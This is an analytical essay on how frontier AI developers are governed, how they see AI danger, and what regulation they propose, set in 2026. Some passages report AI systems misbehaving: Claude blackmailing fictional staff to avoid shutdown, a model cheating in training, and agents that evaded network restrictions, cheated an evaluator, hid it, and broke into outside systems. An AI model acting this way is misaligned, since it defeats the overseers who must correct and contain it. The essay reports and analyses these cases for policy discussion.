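Critics have doubted the trust's independence since long before the flotation. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish the trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily because Anthropic had not published the terms. In October 2026, the LessWrong post still included a request for both the trust agreement and a related voting agreement. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its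 prospectus later that month, which resolved part of the complaint. The criticism of the trust's independence still has some force because the founders can override the trust with employees' help.

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic justifies the trust by pointing to a weakness in the public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. Directors whom only shareholders can remove have a reason to put shareholders first, while a board majority chosen by people with no financial stake has less reason to do so. Anthropic said it saw the trust as an experiment, however.

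In its prospectus, the company defends its override provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Only the trustees elect trustees, so without an override, a trust that became careless or eccentric could keep control of the board indefinitely. But the people with the strongest interest in using the override are the ones the trust is supposed to restrain.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the backgrounds of the four trustees support him. Between them they have run charities, a think tank and a central bank, and one is a distinguished physicist, but none became known for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government. Anthropic's prospectus nevertheless lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant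 to have expertise.

Experience of running institutions helps the trustees with their main task, choosing good directors. It helps less when directors and management disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Trustees who cannot assess the evidence themselves must decide whose account to trust, the problem OpenAI's directors faced with Altman in 2023. The trust could easily address this criticism by appointing someone who can assess such evidence to its vacant fifth seat.

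Legal scholars are interested in the structure but cautious about it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas calling it "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He also called choosing five people to make such decisions a gamble on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model.

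That gap probably matters less than it seems, because directors can give a chief executive orders on any subject. But without an explicit rule, someone has to bring the disagreement to the board before the release goes ahead.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, compared Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's in a paper that Fortune covered in June. He judged Anthropic's the better model, but did not think it had resolved the tension between mission and profit. The main difference was that Anthropic's investors could end the trust's control. Fried made the comparison before the flotation. If the founders now control that power, outside investors have lost much of the protection that set Anthropic apart.

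### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more power over OpenAI's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's board, but it is less separate from the board it oversees. It can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's public benefit corporation. Stokel-Walker traces this right to the agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general before its October 2025 restructuring.

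The foundation's control of OpenAI's board does not depend on how much of the company it owns. It held 26% after the restructuring, and it would keep that control even if its percentage fell because OpenAI sold new shares to investors.

OpenAI's foundation can also block individual releases through its Safety and Security Committee. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

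In the example, OpenAI's directors could stop the model without dismissing Altman. This is an improvement on 2023, when the board's strongest power was to remove him, and using it nearly destroyed the company. Delaying one model would hurt investors and employees much less than losing the chief executive, so they would have less reason to revolt. The committee would still need enough accurate information to know when to act.

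The main weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If those directors wanted to release a model, the foundation would be unlikely to block the release, because they would have to overrule themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She thinks the 2025 settlement is better than the earlier plans, but says it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little.

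Two people on the foundation's board are more independent of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment gives OpenAI's foundation the kind of expertise Mowshowitz finds missing from Anthropic's trust. But two directors cannot outvote the rest, so their influence depends on the committee's authority and their ability to persuade the other directors.

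OpenAI cannot easily remove that authority on its own, because it is part of the settlement with the attorneys general. Fried thinks the company might ask them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. He said Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". The attorneys general can refuse, and they own no shares in OpenAI. No public official plays a comparable role for Anthropic's trust.

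### Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Microsoft

At the other developers, control depends on the votes attached to shares. Management or the board can set up safety teams and review committees, but can also abolish them.

Google DeepMind's leaders can be overruled because it is a division of a much larger company. If Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day control from Demis Hassabis in August 2026, refused to release a model, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule or replace him. Alphabet's directors could overrule Pichai. The directors answer to shareholders, and Page and Brin have long held slightly more than half of the votes between them through special shares that carry ten votes each. They no longer manage the company day to day, but both sit on its board.

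Pichai is therefore easier to overrule than a founder who runs the company. He has no controlling block of shares, and he could not keep his job for long if Page and Brin together opposed him. The founders' power also limits the other directors, who could block a release against Pichai's wishes but would need the founders' support, or at least their indifference, to keep it blocked.

Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the investment platform Webull, though he owns a much smaller part of the company. He is both chief executive and chairman. Meta's directors could vote to stop a release, but he could then use his shares to replace them with people who would allow it. The directors can warn him, delay him or resign in public, but they can't reliably overrule him.

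SpaceX's directors, who also oversee its rocket and satellite businesses, would decide whether to stop one of xAI's models. SpaceX has two classes of shares too, which give Musk, its chief executive, much more voting power than his financial stake would. He held about 79% of the votes according to regulatory filings from before SpaceX's flotation, but the flotation and the merger with xAI may have changed the exact figure. As long as he keeps a majority, his directors are in the same position as Zuckerberg's.

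Anthropic's founders together hold a smaller majority than either man holds alone. Zuckerberg can reverse a decision about a release on his own, whereas Dario Amodei would need three co-founders to control the general vote, and even with it they could not remove the trust's four directors. The arrangement protects Anthropic's management from investors about as well as Meta's does, but it gives the chief executive less protection from his colleagues.

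Microsoft has no controlling founder. Each share carries one vote, and the largest holders are fund managers. Satya Nadella, the chief executive and chairman, could not use his own shares to reinstate himself if the other directors dismissed him. Microsoft's directors might have the most freedom to act of any board in the table.

Microsoft's directors would have less reason to stop a release, because directors of an ordinary company have to justify that decision mainly by the harm the release could do to the company, such as lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation. They could often make that case, since a harmful model would probably harm Microsoft too. The case would be weaker if most of the harm would fall on other people, or if a competitor was about to release a similar model anyway. Mustafa Suleyman has promised that Microsoft's superintelligence will stay under human control,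 but no trust or foundation could replace Microsoft's directors if they let the company abandon that promise.

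## What does each developer think the main danger is?

The people who run frontier AI companies disagree about the main danger. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published the essay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic sees misbehaving models as a sign that people could lose control of AI, while Zuckerberg worries more about control being concentrated among too few people.

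| Developer | Main danger | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that escapes control, or that helps terrorists and autocrats | Safety-minded companies at the frontier, and rules for everyone |
| OpenAI | A few people controlling AGI and, more recently, nobody controlling it | Wide access, with each advance released in steps |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse and loss of control during a commercial race | Careful science and shared standards |
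| Meta | Concentrated control | A "personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| xAI | AI trained to be untruthful, and control by rivals | AI that seeks the truth |
| Microsoft | AI that acts outside human direction | AI that puts human control first |
| Safe Superintelligence | Commercial pressure on safety work | Research first, with few or no products |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company that fears AI would build it. It argues that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, so systems that match people at most intellectual work could arrive within a decade. Anthropic says nobody knows how to make such systems reliably behave well, and that checking them will get harder as they improve, much as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It also says safety researchers need the most capable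 models, because some dangers may appear only near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic concluded that people who put safety first should work at the frontier.

That conclusion also depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. Amodei defends this premise in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on.

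The essay describes a scenario in which 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would have five worries about this "country of geniuses in a datacenter": it might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might hire its citizens, a dictator might use it to seize power, it might wreck the economy by outcompeting everyone, and the speed of change might destabilise society.

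Amodei argues that developers can't predict everything training will do to a model, that some of the surprises will be destructive, and that a capable model could persist in destructive behaviour. He cites experiments in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. In another experiment, a model was told not to cheat in training, cheated anyway, and then misbehaved in other ways. Researchers fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome in those exercises, a remedy few people would have guessed. Amodei doesn't think AI is bound to turn on people, and he criticises those who do for treating a loose argument about incentives as proof.

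On terrorism, Amodei worries that AI could give people who want to commit mass murder the skills to do it. Today, someone able to make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a lot to lose, so few such people want to use one. An AI that coached an ordinary person through each step would remove this protection. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic added filters in response, which by its own figures account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

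Amodei worries even more about governments and other powerful groups. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies that use it against their own citizens. He also includes AI companies, which could manipulate their huge user bases.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race it fears. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak complains that the statement ignores the pressure on founders, funders and staff to go faster, and doesn't consider how other laboratories will react. Anthropic did admit that safety research at the frontier could speed up dangerous technology. It said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

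*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, reports a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Private assurances are hard to verify, but Anthropic's own account of holding Claude back suggests that it once cared about staying behind the leaders. Quartz similarly observes that Amodei, in his January essay, calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" while helping to lead the pursuit of that money.

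Anthropic's best reply is that its absence would not have stopped anyone else, and that a leading company can influence laws and industry habits. This reply was more convincing when Anthropic was behind, because a company adds little to the leaders' speed by following them but gives everyone else a reason to hurry once it is in front. In January, Amodei could see a path only to "a slight moderation" in the pace, but by September he was calling on the whole industry to pace itself.

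### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI promised to use its influence to make sure that AGI benefits everyone and doesn't "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. Like Anthropic later, it concluded that it had to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

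OpenAI proposed an unusual remedy for the race. It would stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The logic is sound, since a leader with no close rival can take its time. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were safe enough to help, and it left the details to be worked out case by case.

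*Not For Private Gain* noted that this promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but the promise is not among the five principles in Altman's *Our principles* (2026). Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", which is a milder commitment than giving up the race to someone else.

Altman is now most concerned with who will hold power. He thinks either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be spread widely among people, and he wants to put AI in as many hands as possible. He also wants to release it in steps, so that society can get used to each level of ability before the next. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares this with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests.

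However, societies took decades to make cars safer, and OpenAI does not expect them to have decades to adapt to AI. Altman and Pachocki think that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and that AI research done by AI will soon determine the pace of progress. Releasing models in steps helps only if people have time to learn from one before the next arrives. Altman's main example is GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about publishing in 2019. He now calls that worry misplaced, but one harmless weak model is little evidence that a strong one would be harmless.

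The theory also suits OpenAI's business, since a company that sells subscriptions would want wide access in any case. The Decoder wrote that the principles double as a justification for OpenAI's commercial decisions, and Altman uses them to explain why the company buys so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

OpenAI has partly answered the objection about speed by changing its view. It used to worry mainly about who would control AGI, and it now worries more openly that no one will. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had acknowledged gaps in its knowledge of how to safely pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs the next, more capable generation of AI with little human help. Landymore reported that when Altman called for limits on superintelligence in November, he said the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety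 measures grow.

### The influence of effective altruism

Some of the ideas behind OpenAI and Anthropic are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and whose members often rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Several of Anthropic's early investors also came from the movement, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

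Effective altruism's effect on decisions is harder to trace than the money. The headline of a 2023 article by McMillan and Seetharaman presents Altman's firing as a sign of the movement's influence and his return as a sign of its limits. But when the directors and executives involved testified in 2026, they talked mostly about Altman's honesty. Effective altruism probably shaped which dangers the two companies took seriously early on, but it is a poor explanation of what they do now, when far more of their money comes from investors with no connection to the movement.

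### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis has long described AGI as a scientific project. DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. His favourite example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, and DeepMind gave its predictions to scientists for free. On this view, AI is well worth building, and researchers can study its dangers like any other scientific problem, provided they have time. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety concentrated on two of those dangers, deliberate misuse and AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

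A commercial race rewards haste. Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. To address this, he proposed in July 2026 the industry-funded standards body that Google favours.

Google is one of the main competitors in that race, so Hassabis has to uphold the scientific ideal inside a company that needs products. In his defence, shared standards are a sensible answer to this problem. A laboratory that waits alone loses ground, but it loses less by being cautious if every laboratory has to pass the same test.

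### Meta

Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). His *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) had already contrasted AI as a tool for personal empowerment with AI as a replacement for large parts of society. His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, develops this contrast into a theory of safety.

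Zuckerberg argues that no single AI could be good to everyone, however well designed, because people have conflicting values. He says concentrated power has rarely been benevolent, whereas people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. He therefore thinks everyone should have a superintelligent assistant that pursues its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than the values of the company that made it. For example, he thinks that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win bad cases, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

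In his view, then, the most dangerous thing a leading laboratory could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself. Even a company that did so out of caution would be creating a superintelligence that nobody else could check.

Seven months earlier, Amodei had objected to the idea of a balance of power among AI systems. Developers train their systems in similar ways, so many could fail together. Because training is so expensive, most systems may also derive from a few underlying models. And where attack is easier than defence, a small number of bad systems could do great harm even if the good ones outnumber them. The lawyer example avoids this last problem because a court gives both sides a turn to speak, whereas a terrorist with a new virus would not wait for defenders to respond.

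Meta's plan would also leave a lot of power with Meta. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* points out that Zuckerberg says everyone should have access to AI, but not that everyone should be free to develop it. Billions of people could each direct their own assistant and still depend on one company's models and computers. Zuckerberg responds that there should be several frontier laboratories with different values, and that he shouldn't be the sole judge of what Meta releases. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and check each release against them, but his votes still allow him to replace those directors.

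Recursive self-improvement is the hardest problem for his theory. He accepts that an AI working on its own efficiency might get 100 times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes using enough computing power on self-improvement to keep up with competitors, while leaving the "significant majority" of it under people's direction. But if a tenth of the world's computers became 100 times more effective, they would do about eleven times the work of all the rest. The balance would hold only if the improvements spread quickly to other computers, or if several laboratories made them at about the same time, as he hopes.

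### Musk, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk objects to training AI to be politically correct because he thinks this teaches it to lie, and that an AI that lies is dangerous. In April 2023 he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He also fears that a competitor will control AGI, a fear that goes back to his quarrel with Google's Larry Page.

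However, an AI could find people interesting without caring about their welfare, just as scientists cage many animals that interest them. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good answer when a truth-seeking AI is trained. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects, and xAI then changed the model's instructions. Musk is right that honesty matters for safety, since developers can't oversee a model that deceives them, but an honest model could still do harm.

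Microsoft worries about AI that acts outside human direction. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to the magazine THE Journal. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to get around the rules. These requirements make the models less useful, so Microsoft might lose customers to a competitor whose models finish more tasks. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, so nobody could yet say how much less useful the models would be. Obedience also doesn't help much when the person giving the orders has bad intentions, which is what worries Zuckerberg.

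Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing before reaching its goal, on the assumption that products distract a laboratory from safety and rush its decisions. OpenAI argues instead for gradual release, because a laboratory that releases nothing learns little about how its systems behave among millions of users and gives the public no time to prepare. Safe Superintelligence's founder, Ilya Sutskever, has come to accept part of this argument. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually and ahead of time. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition about slowing development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

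### Open weights: spread AI or contain it?

The argument over open weights tests these theories in practice. After Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to keep out competitors.

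Two days later, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. It had just over 25 signatories at launch, according to Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. Willison found that it had 235 signatories by August 2, including OpenAI. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Google, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Of the seven developers compared here, only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are missing from it.

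The letter's signatories say that open weights create competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training their own models. On safety, they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that altered copies are hard to trace.

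Anthropic published Amodei's reply on July 27. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than the United States. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear is misuse, for which he thinks open models may well be riskier. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not stop terrorists, and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in addition to the controls on chips and distillation.

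The letter did not commit its signatories to publishing anything. OpenAI and Google could sign and keep their best models closed, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers can run open models. Meta had not published the weights of its newest flagship model, although Zuckerberg promised in August to resume releasing "some" open models. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that these companies believe openness makes the most powerful AI safer. Warning about open models is consistent with opposing a ban on them, but OpenAI also endorsed the letter's claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, which is harder to reconcile with its warnings.

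Anthropic's position suits its interests too, because it sells access to closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks has accused Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. His accusation fits the proposed tests better than a ban, which Amodei rejected. The tests would also cover Claude, but they would probably be harder on open models. A company that finds a problem can add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

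Commercial motives aside, the two camps are closer on cyberattacks than their statements suggest. The letter's case for arming defenders is about cybersecurity, where Amodei wrote in January that there was at least some hope of defence keeping up with attack. They disagree much more about biology, which the letter does not mention. Amodei expects that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years at best. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, but would change his approach if harmful examples began to emerge.

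Waiting for examples of harm is reasonable when the first ones are likely to be small, but it is a bad policy for pandemics, because the first one could kill millions and the model that helped cause it would still be on people's computers. Amodei has the better argument there, at least for models that testing shows to be dangerous. It is less clear that his remedy would work. He admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so it would need cooperation from the Chinese government, the one he fears most. He thinks China might agree because it doesn't want to suffer a biological attack either.

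## What powers would each developer give to governments?

Amodei's plan for compulsory tests is one of several that developers proposed to the US government in 2026. The plans differ most on whether officials could stop a release.

US officials already hold back some models. ARI (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer whose releases can be blocked this way has a commercial reason to want written rules, even strict ones, because it can plan around them. Developers therefore have less to lose by calling for regulation than they did in 2023.

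For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the table follows the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues.

| Developer | Who checks a model, and when | Who pays | Can the government block a release? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer, and an outside evaluator at regular intervals | Preferably the government or a shared fund | Yes, for listed violations | Stays, unless a strong federal law covers the same ground |
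| OpenAI | A federal centre tests the most advanced models, and outside auditors check the company | Developers hire their auditors | The evaluator cannot | Becomes the basis of one national system |
| Google | The developer, before releasing a much more capable model | The industry | No general power to block | No explicit position |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Unclear | Yes, by refusing a licence | Unclear |
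| Meta | The government, during training | Companies supply models and staff | No | Unclear |

### Anthropic's agency

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws were no longer enough. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity. He compared powerful models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

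Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a report on each major new model and, at least every six months, an assessment of the overall risk. That assessment would include any substantially riskier models that the developer uses only internally.

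Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to begin regular reviews by an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish its own view of the risk. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one, so Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from public money or a shared industry fund and assigning the best evaluators at random. A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

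The comparison with the FAA is loose, because the FAA has to approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers a range of options, and in the one it describes most fully, the agency would look for violations instead of approving each model in advance. It could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

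One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But if a competent evaluator mistakenly cleared a dangerous model, the agency would have no grounds to intervene.

By November, Amodei had gone further and suggested giving the government authority to block training as well as releases, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

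Anthropic also wants states to keep most of their power. Under its framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only on the specific functions those rules cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei adds that people should still be able to sue a company that obeys the law if its carelessness causes harm. A single national rulebook with legal immunity would be cheaper for Anthropic, so this part of its plan is better evidence of sincere belief than the part about testing.

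### OpenAI's federal testing centre

OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* on June 3, 2026, eight days before Anthropic published its plan. The blueprint would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the government, the main federal institution for frontier safety. *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, published in OpenAI's newsletter, describes CAISI setting standards, certifying evaluators and coordinating their work. CAISI would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement.

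The obligations OpenAI proposes for developers look much like Anthropic's. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, they include risk evaluations, published safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports, security for model weights and protection for whistleblowers.

The two plans differ over what happens when a model does badly in an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment. It also notes that policymakers would still have to build most of what the plan depends on, including the institutions that would assess models. An evaluator without a veto can still embarrass a company or give a court useful evidence, but that may take months, and the developer could release the model long before then.

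Altman has asked for stronger government powers in emergencies. Axios reported in July that he had talked to the White House about tools for slowing AI development, and that he wanted the government to hold those tools and decide whether to use them. It would be odd to let a government slow the whole industry but not stop a single model, unless OpenAI expects danger to come mainly from how fast companies are racing to develop AI.

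Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states would pass similar safety laws first, and Congress would then build on them. In its essay on the idea, OpenAI says this should make it easier to establish "a single national frontier safety regime". Pielemeier and colleagues explain that the federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, while states would lead on child safety, energy and education. OpenAI thus sees state laws on frontier safety as a step towards a national standard, whereas Anthropic wants states to remain free to go further once that standard exists.

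### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Musk

Google's official plan is milder than the one Demis Hassabis proposed on July 14. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded "Frontier AI Standards Body", under federal oversight, to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent outsiders to do this testing and a single body to have the power to restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

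Google's paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, keeps industry funding and federal supervision. But a developer would itself certify a "significantly more capable" model to the new body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, before releasing it. Established audit firms would check on developers once a year.

A regulator funded by industry can still be strong. American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, which is supervised by a federal agency and can fine them or expel them from the business. The weakness in Google's plan is that the developer judges its own model when it most wants to release it.

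Microsoft's 2023 paper proposed stricter controls. Developers would need a licence from a new regulator before deploying powerful models, and the data centres that train those models would also need licences. Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving AI system.

It is unclear whether Microsoft still wants all this. Its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current situation as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and Mustafa Suleyman told Axios around the start of December that "there is no path forward without regulation". Neither man called for licensing in these remarks, though both remarks are compatible with it.

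Meta's offer of partly trained models and technical staff would give officials an early look without delaying a release. It could also reveal dangers before the company starts using a model internally, whereas a check just before release would come too late for that. However, a model can gain important abilities in the last stages of training, so officials who approved of the early version could be wrong about the finished one. Meta would also give them no power to act on a bad result. Pielemeier and colleagues add that Zuckerberg's essay does not mention outside audits, but that it is the only one of the five companies' plans to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

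Elon Musk has backed the idea of slowing down AI development. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither statement specifies which official should be able to stop xAI from releasing a model.

### The incidents of summer 2026

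The June plans focused on the models that developers release. That summer, several developers disclosed that models had caused trouble before release, during training or testing.

The most serious case was at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in its internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Nobody directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that when OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted the tests, the agents built a new one within days. Engineers had noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

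After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered any of these incidents, which helps explain why later proposals also covered training.

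On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that the industry may need more time if AI begins to automate AI research, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical or political means to slow everyone down together.

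In total, 1,386 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, commenting that AI was progressing at a rate "our society might not be ready for". So not everyone who builds Meta's models shares Zuckerberg's opposition to delays. But the signatories wrote in a personal capacity, and supporting the ability to slow AI development is a smaller commitment than supporting a slowdown.

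### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The OpenAI incident also worried him, because a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could do far more damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a network of hijacked computers.

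He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use that time for safety research.

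His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The order makes sense because a promise to slow down is of little use if nobody can check it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

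In a reply the same day, Altman agreed on the need to pace and promised to admit evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but concluded that the competing companies should not set the pace.

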